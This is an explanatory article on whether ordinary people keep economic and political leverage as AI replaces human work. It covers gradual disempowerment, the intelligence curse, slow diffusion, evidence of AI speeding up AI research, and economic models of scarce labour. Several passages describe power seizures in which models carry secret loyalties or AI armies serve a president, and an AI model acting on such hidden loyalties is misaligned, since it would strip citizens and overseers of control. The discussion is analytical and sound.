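# Scenarios in which citizens keep or gain leverage from advanced AI

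## What citizen leverage is and why AI might end it

Citizen leverage is the ability of ordinary people to make governments and companies take their interests into account. People have it because others need them, because they can punish anyone who ignores them, or because they hold rights that are hard to revoke. Artificial intelligence (AI) threatens it because most people's influence depends largely on their work, and AI companies are trying to build systems that can do that work. The current form of this worry comes from two 2025 texts, which both argue that ordinary people could lose their influence even if nobody stages a coup and AI systems do exactly what their owners ask.

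Other writers disagree, for various reasons. Some expect AI to spread slowly through firms and offices, or expect certain human tasks to stay scarce and so keep their price. Others put their hope in AI that advises and organises ordinary people, technology that favours defence, public ownership of AI profits, or companies and governments that have to compete for customers and voters. The heads of AI companies have also made promises. Whether any of this answers the pessimists depends on what they claim and on what leverage consists of.

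### Where leverage comes from

One source of citizens' leverage is that states have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) follows the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this need as a main reason why states became more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers had reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Companies need people too. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (2025), cites the stock options, free meals and laundry service that Silicon Valley firms offered to attract programmers. Its chapter on the social contract gives a much older example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Once iron could arm a large part of the population,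 mass infantry replaced the charioteers, and economic inequality fell.

People can also punish or obstruct those in power. They strike, boycott, protest and vote governments out, and a clerk or a soldier can refuse an order. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many people to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the project can be.

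The remaining source of leverage is rights and property that are hard to revoke, such as a constitutional right to vote, a pension claim or a block of shares. Their holders can benefit without having to be useful or threatening. How hard they are to revoke varies, though, and governments have seized property and withdrawn civil rights within a few years, often legally.

These sources of leverage overlap. Voting is a right that also lets citizens penalise politicians, and a strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Much of the pessimistic case rests on the claim that votes, protests and rights all depend on citizens being needed, and do so more than most people realise. Kulveit and colleagues make this point by distinguishing explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have simply because economies and states cannot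 run without their labour and thought.

### A general strike under two budgets

A government's need for workers adds to their power to impose costs on it. In an invented example, a government collects 100 million a day, 80 million of it from taxes on wages, and the unions call a general strike over a demand that would cost the government 300 million in total. The strike removes 80 million of revenue a day, so after four days the government has lost 320 million, more than it would have lost by giving in at the start.

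Some years later, AI does most of the work. The government still collects 100 million a day, but only 10 million comes from wages. The other 90 million comes from taxes on companies whose machines keep running during a strike. Meeting the same demand would now cost the government as much as it loses in thirty days of stoppage. The strikers go unpaid all that time, and many will run out of savings before the government has any financial reason to talk.

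The arithmetic leaves out several things. Under the old budget, a strike would also shut factories and reduce the remaining 20 million, so the figures understate the workers' strength. Under the new budget, a small group could still win if it ran something that AI could not run. Voters can dismiss the government in both cases. The shift in revenue directly weakens the strike, but optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about how it affects the vote.

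Tax law already contains the mechanism behind the shift. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that employers owe payroll tax only on what they pay human employees. A firm that replaces staff with AI therefore reduces both its tax bill and the state's income.

### The argument from gradual disempowerment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" more broadly, to include the agents and robots that developers build on such models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts,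 are published. Agents matter here because they can fill a job, whereas a chatbot only helps someone do it. Open weights matter because they affect who can use AI without its developer's permission.

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that these systems serve human wants fairly well today. Their reason is that the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century.

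Earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people to move into harder ones. A calculator did the sum, but somebody still had to decide which sum to do. AI could do both, and firms would adopt it because their rivals would. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, likewise argues that competition could force companies to automate even if they would prefer to keep their human staff. Some of the damage would come early, because students and employers who expect AI to take over an occupation stop investing in its skills, which makes the takeover more likely.

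As wages shrink, households have less to spend, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale. Companies then produce more for whoever does have money. The state also changes in three ways. Its tax revenue comes from AI profits instead of citizens' labour, as in the invented budget above. Its police and army need fewer people, so it is no longer restrained by having to recruit from the population it might mistreat, or by the risk that soldiers will disobey. And if AI systems draft and interpret the laws, human officials lose the discretion to soften bad rules, and citizens may no longer be able to understand the rules. Culture changes too, as AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape people's opinions.

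If one system fails, a healthy one might rescue it. Parliament, for example, could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this redistribution would shift the burden onto the state just as the state's own reasons to listen to citizens weaken. People who used to fund the government would live on its payments, so the government would have economic leverage over them.

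That step is plausible but far from proven. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians court them eagerly. A defender of the thesis would say that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire on the same terms. Nobody has yet observed a democracy in which nearly everyone is a pensioner, so the example cannot settle the matter.

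The paper distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even basic needs become hard to meet. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could end in human extinction. The extreme outcome requires much stronger assumptions about what AI systems would control, so a reader can accept the milder one without it. The evidence throughout is history and analogy. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the implicit pull of human labour is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it, which also makes their thesis hard to test.

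### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion, but they focus more on the incentives of the powerful than on gradual change in whole systems. They use the term "intelligence curse" for what happens when states and companies that earn their wealth from AI labour lose the incentive to invest in people.

Drago and Laine's scenario begins inside the firm, with an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's tasks 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. At first, most companies would stop hiring at entry level rather than fire anyone. A recession or a bad quarter would then prompt layoffs, and each new generation of AI would replace workers one layer further up the organisation chart, eventually reaching the executives. They call this pyramid replacement. They concede that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow it, and that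 the last stage, a firm with no human employees, is speculative.

An investor with billions may still struggle to get things done today, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise, and tend to care about things other than the investor's plans. Anyone who can pay for enough computing power can copy an AI system that matches these people, and it will not turn down the job. Wealthy people could then get results far more easily than they do now. Labour is the main source of leverage for people without wealth, and its price would fall.

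Drago and Laine explain why governments might let this happen by pointing to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and little on taxes paid by their people. The resource curse is the claim that such states tend to be less democratic or worse governed, since a ruler who sells oil gains little revenue from better schools. *The Intelligence Curse* gauges whether the curse is taking hold by whether ordinary countries' budgets come to look more like those of resource states. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil. The comparison also includes Norway, a thriving democracy that gets about 30% from oil, so the gauge measures exposure to the danger and cannot show that the harm has occurred.

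They expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people to work in government and serve as soldiers, and advanced AI with robotics could do those jobs too. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody has to pay for the school, and neither a government with no use for educated workers nor parents without wages would be likely to do so.

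The analogy supports a claim about incentives. *The Intelligence Curse* says that economic incentives shape societies in the long run without fixing the result, and that culture and institutions have great inertia. It compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, of which only Oman built broad public services. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the analogy with resource-rich states less carefully. It lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on health. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also reject the idea that the curse is inevitable, and they propose technologies and democratic reforms against it.

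### Power grabs and slow loss

In her conversation with Qureshi, Hadshar gives two examples of someone deliberately using AI to seize power. In one, the head of an AI company builds secret loyalties into its models and uses them to take control of government systems. In the other, a president fills the army with AI that is personally loyal to the president and then cancels elections. Citizens could also lose leverage gradually, without anyone planning it, as companies automate to keep up with rivals, governments automate to save money, and voters take the benefits.

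Hadshar describes a United States where elections continue after citizens have slowly lost their leverage. Biased AI systems help parties pick candidates who suit the large technology companies, the candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment outside the electoral process. Gradual loss of leverage and the risk of a coup reinforce each other, since people who have lost their economic power are less able to resist a coup. But the two dangers require different protections. For example, an audit that finds a secret loyalty in a military AI system doesn't make the government depend on taxes from wages again.

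### Four premises

The pessimistic conclusion rests on four separate claims, and someone who rejects it has to say which of them is false.

1. AI replaces nearly all work. If people keep even a modest set of tasks that the economy cannot do without, they keep some of the leverage that comes from being needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies an assumption underneath this premise: technological progress continues without interruption while societies come under growing strain.

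2. The income from AI reaches few hands. Drago and Laine expect it to go to AI companies, the states that house them, and the owners of chips, energy and land. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) holds that both the older automation of routine tasks and the present wave shift income from workers to owners of capital. That supports the premise only in part, because pension funds and governments can own capital too.

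3. Institutions follow economic need. On this view schools, civil liberties and even meaningful elections survive because states and companies profit from capable, willing people, and they decay once the profit is gone. Rentier states are the main evidence. Democracies that kept serving their citizens without needing their labour would be the main evidence against it.

4. People act too late. Almost everyone stands to lose, so one would expect them to stop the process, and Hadshar told Qureshi that she regards this as the strongest objection to her view. Her reply is that change may outrun institutions built for human speed, that people may not notice what is happening or may be busy with other crises, and that rising wealth may buy off those who could resist. Kulveit and colleagues add that any country that restrains AI gives up economic gains to countries that do not. The token-tax proposal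 in *Position* depends on the same worry about timing, since it urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to want it.

Wide ownership of AI wealth would remove much of what Drago and Laine fear, because people would again have money to make demands. It would do less to reassure Kulveit and colleagues, whose milder end state already allows for citizens who live well on capital income or public payments. A dividend alone would not give those citizens back their say, which they lost because markets and governments can now function without them.

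## AI as normal technology: the case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout. This slow spread is their main reason for doubting two assumptions of the pessimistic case, that AI will replace nearly all work and that people will respond too late. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet.

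In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" does not mean "minor". He and Kapoor also accept that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable, but they disagree with the pessimists about how fast those capabilities will change life outside the laboratory. They present slow change as their median expectation and decline to put probabilities on it.

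### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, often along with changes in laws, norms and how firms organise work. AI affects jobs mainly in the later stages, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

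Each stage faces delays. In invention, researchers crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Computing costs and growing secrecy among companies may also slow research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely much on these limits, though, because they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

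Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers could safely expand the driving only a little each round. In office work, much of what employees know is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

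Adopters have reasons to be careful too. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

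The main historical precedent in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electric motor. Paul David, an economic historian, showed that nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity. Electrification alone brought factory owners little gain. The gains came once they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms had to learn how to do this by experiment.

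The comparison has a weakness, because an AI system can draft the new procedures and train the staff in them, whereas an electric motor could not advise the factory owner on where to put the machines. This could shorten the delay considerably, but some delay would remain because the system would still have to learn what nobody wrote down, and a hospital would still have to find out whether patients do better.

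### Capability, power and the work that remains

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They argue that a very capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain power, so they concentrate on making its goals match human wishes, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power.

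"AI as Normal Technology" describes many ways for people to keep control of AI systems. It rejects requiring a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. The options between that and fully trusting the machine include audits, alarms that call in a human when a system behaves oddly, circuit breakers that shut it off, and limits on the data and tools it can reach.

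"AI as Normal Technology" expects more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do, just as many factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Specifying takes more work than it sounds, as anyone who has commissioned software knows. The paper also cites Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who inspect the vehicle, secure the load, make repairs and talk to customers as well as drive. They would still have much of this to do if a computer drove on the motorway.

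Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will push firms to supervise AI well, since badly supervised AI makes too many costly errors. They add that a task loses value once machines do it cheaply, so people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Economists have also modelled this idea formally.

The forecast covers the share of human work that will be supervision, but not how many people will do that work or what it will pay. It is consistent with one supervisor per truck or one per thousand trucks, but only the first would leave truckers with much bargaining power.

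### Two predictions about human limits

If people with good tools can match AI in most fields, they can feasibly supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor think chess, where machines far outplay people, is unusual because calculating speed decides the game. In other fields, they argue, chance affects outcomes so much that skilled people already perform close to the limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

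An AI system has since won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus. The win suggests that machines can compete with good forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor allowed for a machine that matches them. A single win is weak evidence of whether, or by how much, the system would beat the pooled forecast of a trained team. Narayanan and Kapoor also left it unclear how to treat human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen. It is therefore unclear whether a machine that won mainly by being better calibrated would count against their claim. Several seasons of geopolitical questions against trained teams would be a much better test.

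The result on persuasion is a stronger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test of this type, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, the new result doesn't test their prediction either, because donors have not clearly acted against their own interests.

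It does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If experts were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, a threefold advantage should not have been possible. Most of what parties and companies want from citizens, such as a vote or a signature, is also easy to give, so an AI system could shift many votes and signatures without getting anyone to do something plainly self-destructive.

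### What firms were doing in 2026

Critics of the slow-diffusion case often point out that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. About 40% of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that computers were expensive, while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and that most people used generative AI only occasionally. In August 2024, its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

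Newer figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026. At that rate, the share would reach half in late 2029. That would be quick compared with electrification, although adoption seldom grows at a constant rate.

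Large firms are further ahead. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that about 40% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, up from about 30% in February. The earlier rise, from about 12% in September 2025, is mostly due to a change of wording, because the Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about AI in any business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence", which may again make the results harder to compare over time.

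Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are most dangerous. Kent Applied's chart shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses use AI, more than the average for all businesses, but the question covers use in any business function. A clinic that drafts its letters with a chatbot therefore counts as much as one that lets software choose treatments. Only widespread use of the second kind would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

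Surveys that measure depth of use support the case for slow diffusion more clearly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

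The same gap between using AI and reorganising around it appears among small firms. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its own training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI. Of those users, 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, 6% had cut staff because of it and 5% had added staff. Owners who complete such a programme are not typical, so the 86% is a poor guide to adoption across the country. The 18% is more informative, because it shows that few firms had reorganised even in this keen group.

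All these surveys cover only the past, and a firm that has stopped hiring juniors may truthfully report that nobody has lost a job to AI. Their results up to 2026 fit slow diffusion well, but they would look much the same in the early years of a fast transition.

### Programmers and AI researchers

One would expect the barriers to AI adoption to be weakest in software, because programs are digital from the start, a computer can test many of them automatically, and mistakes often do little harm. Narayanan acknowledged in his keynote that the pressure to adapt had reached programmers and AI researchers before lawyers or journalists. In June 2026, he and Kapoor nevertheless published an essay titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The title adds an unconditional forecast to an observation. That forecast goes further than their general framework supports, since the framework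 concerns the pace of change and extends only to the medium term.

AI research is the other early case. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) at the invitation of Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

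The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a central estimate that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's judgement that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research.

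Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but says that publishing the causes would help other developers go faster too. Lorica notes that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power.

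Even if the doubling is real, it concerns invention, so it doesn't contradict a claim about diffusion. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that automation would take over AI research gradually, not in one dramatic moment. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and McCandlish reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the company. If the answers are at all accurate, though, most of the individual gain is not turning into faster model development.

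Other findings fit the slow-diffusion view less well. METR's team saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next twelve months, although Infobae reports that the team changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and lacks confidence in this conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

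Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks give too much weight to well-defined tasks. A bar exam tests recall of legal knowledge, but a lawyer spends her day on filings that have no single right answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint using newer data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He argues that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter, and are lengthening more slowly, than popular forecasts imply. Anthropic has not released comparable detail, so the strongest evidence of acceleration and the strongest evidence of messy, slow progress come from different companies and are hard to compare.

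### "Unless and until"

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. This loop, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, is called recursive self-improvement. The objection is that if such a loop takes hold, we can learn little from decades of evidence about dynamos and computers, because electricity never improved itself this way and the new systems could do the slow work of reorganising firms as well as the fast work of writing code.

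METR's findings have strengthened that camp. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes them to mean that progress is several months ahead of the original scenario, though he notes that the acceleration is clear only if one counts unreleased models. His later post *Quickly, There's No Time* discusses the group's revised forecast. Mowshowitz is alarmed himself, but he disagrees with the group about 2027, thinking it less than 50% likely that the year will bring a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research.

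Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had answered the objection a year earlier in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A smarter model still needs a regulator's licence and a hospital's trust. They also cite the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. His 2021 forecasts were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social effects, as he conceded. One forecaster's record doesn't prove much, but this is what one would expect if AI's social effects depend only loosely on its capabilities.

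In that 2025 guide, they said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. But in July 2026, Narayanan told the conference that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones. He gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what might cause one.

This concession is real but limited. Narayanan also argued that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everybody out of work, and said he was not very worried about self-improvement. Only a sudden change in AI's effects on the outside world would refute his position, so it would survive a self-improvement loop confined to the laboratory. This makes the thesis hard to use as a warning system, because observers would have to see the economy change before they knew the exception applied. By then, the time that slow diffusion was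 supposed to provide would be running out.

It is unclear how likely the exception is. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and warns that forecasters, possibly including him, have repeatedly underestimated AI. He wrote before METR's assessment appeared, but a doubled pace of progress doesn't refute him, since a one-off speedup differs from a loop in which each gain produces a larger one. However, his five-to-tenfold estimate depends on measurements that the companies largely control.

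### Resilience or nonproliferation

The two sides of this disagreement favour different policies for powerful AI. One favours nonproliferation, which means keeping it in few hands, for example through export controls, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to absorb shocks, and their reasons directly concern who holds power.

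"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation is unlikely to work. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs allow more developers to build them, so enforcement would have to become harsher every year. The paper also argues that nonproliferation is dangerous where it does work. If thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Restricting AI to a handful of approved companies also concentrates economic and political power in those companies.

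Many of the resilience measures that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends are uncontroversial, or nearly so. They include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, shielding whistleblowers, requiring AI companies to disclose more, building early-warning systems, and helping defenders adopt AI. These measures make sense whichever side is right about superintelligence. The paper also favours competition, including open releases of models, and several regulators instead of one. It acknowledges that wide access reduces the danger of concentrated power but would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

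"AI as Normal Technology" recommends pursuing wide access cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is harder after an open release, because a government can repeal a licensing law but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Both policies carry risks for citizens. Nonproliferation requires them to trust a few companies and the state that licenses them, while open release depends on AI remaining a normal technology.

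### Does time preserve leverage?

If AI diffuses slowly, employers could still need people's work, and governments their taxes, for decades. In the invented budget from before, a general strike over a demand worth 300 million costs the government 80 million a day. Suppose revenue from wages falls from 80 million to 10 million a day in equal steps over forty years, roughly the time electrification took to deliver its benefits. At the start, the strike would match the cost of the demand within four days. After ten years it would take five days, after twenty years seven, after thirty years eleven, and after forty years thirty.

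The amount a day of striking costs the government falls by 17.5 million each decade, but the strike workers would need lengthens by only seven days in the first thirty years and by nineteen in the last ten. This favours people who bargain early and secure something lasting while a short strike is still enough. But early bargaining will seem unnecessary, because the strike they need grows by only one day in the first decade, even though each day of it costs the government about a fifth less by then. A gradual decline is easy to ignore, which is one reason the pessimists gave for expecting people to act too late.

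Narayanan and Kapoor's account includes a source of leverage that the strike leaves out. In their 2025 guide, they argue that because AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it, individuals, institutions and policymakers have many points at which to intervene. Self-driving cars are their best example. US regulators could revoke a company's licence to operate and did so to Cruise, which fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Passengers and pedestrians had this leverage without being economically indispensable, but it depended on a public authority that would act for them and a harm that anyone could trace to a particular company.

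Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrasting case. Researchers still disagree about what harm its recommendation algorithms did, regulators were slow, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on these algorithms. The gradual loss of work looks more like the social media case than like a car crash. When a firm hires fewer people over five years, no single event prompts a regulator to step in, and managers can attribute the decline to other causes, such as interest rates.

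The guide adds that many of the limits on AI's power are external to AI systems "and should be". As that wording suggests, the speed of diffusion depends heavily on choices. A licensing rule, a professional standard or a union contract slows adoption because somebody had the influence to obtain it and still has enough to defend it. Slow diffusion therefore protects citizens' leverage partly because citizens are already using that leverage to slow adoption. If firms or governments weakened those rules, diffusion could speed up without any advance in the technology.

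Narayanan and Kapoor do not promise that ordinary people will do well. They list growing inequality, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the likely harms of normal AI, and they recommend stronger safety nets and taxes on AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Their claim that people and organisations will stay in control of AI would hold even if only a few executives and officials had that control. The claim addresses the fear that machines will take over. Drago and Laine fear that the owners of the machines will stop needing everyone else, which could happen even if AI is well supervised.

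The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis because much of it is classified and the competition works differently. This is a serious gap for citizens' leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers have had to hold back partly because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Armies have bought new weapons quickly before, without having to satisfy customers or keep a licence.

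## Economic models in which human work stays scarce

Slow diffusion only delays the point at which employers stop needing people, but some economists have asked whether that point has to come at all. Their argument depends on bottleneck tasks. Unless more of these tasks get done, doing more of everything else adds little output. If AI can read a million scans a day but a hospital has only one surgeon, she limits how many patients it can treat, and her time becomes more valuable as scans get cheaper. People could then keep their bargaining power even if AI did nearly all the work.

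### A worked example

Economists often use this formula for output that needs two inputs:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of AI, L is the amount of human labour, and a is the weight of AI in production. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below 1, AI and labour are complements, like bricks and mortar, so having more of one is of little use without more of the other. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, like gas and electric heating.

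In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Labour's share of income is then (1 − a)L^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r), where K is the amount of AI, L is the amount of labour, a is the weight on AI, and r is 1 − 1/σ, with σ the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If a is 0.5, L stays at 1, and K grows from 1 to 100, labour's share starts at 50%. It rises to about 99% if the elasticity is 0.5 and falls to about 9% if the elasticity is 2.

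| | Output | Wage | Labour's share | Output lost if everyone stops work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, elasticity 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| K = 1, elasticity 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| K = 100, elasticity 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 100% |
| K = 100, elasticity 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 17% |
| K = 100, AI can also supply L | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

Workers earn more when the elasticity of substitution is 2 than when it is 0.5, because output grows thirtyfold instead of doubling. But a general strike would cut output by only a sixth at an elasticity of 2, whereas at 0.5 it would stop production entirely. The economy with easier substitution therefore gives workers higher pay but less leverage.

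The bottom row drops the assumption that only people can supply L. If one unit of AI can do the work of one unit of labour, the economy has 101 interchangeable units. Firms divide them evenly between the two tasks, and output reaches 50.5 at either elasticity. The wage falls back to 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, the scarcity of labour gave workers nearly all the income, but it also limited output so much that automating the human task multiplies it by about 25. AI companies therefore have a very strong incentive to automate that task.

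The scarce input need not be human. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers computing power for experiments and high-quality data as possible bottlenecks in AI research, alongside human labour. Where chips or data are the bottleneck, their owners collect the income the surgeon would have earned.

### Wages when AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power grows without limit and that the world develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in the supply or value of that work. His examples include policing, producing energy and advancing science. He calls work supplementary if the economy can grow without it, and suggests the arts, hospitality,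 customer support and judging court cases as examples.

In Restrepo's model, people cannot remain the only ones doing bottleneck work. If they were, the supply of that work would stay fixed, because the number of people is fixed, while AI did more and more of everything else. The price of the work would rise until it became cheaper to use computers instead. People might still do such work alongside AI, but each person would earn only the value of the computing power their work saved.

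For example, suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and replacing one unit of human labour takes ten units of AI instead of one. With 100 units of AI, the wage is about 1.15 and labour's share is 9%. With 1,000 units, the wage is still capped at about 1.15, but labour's share falls to 1%.

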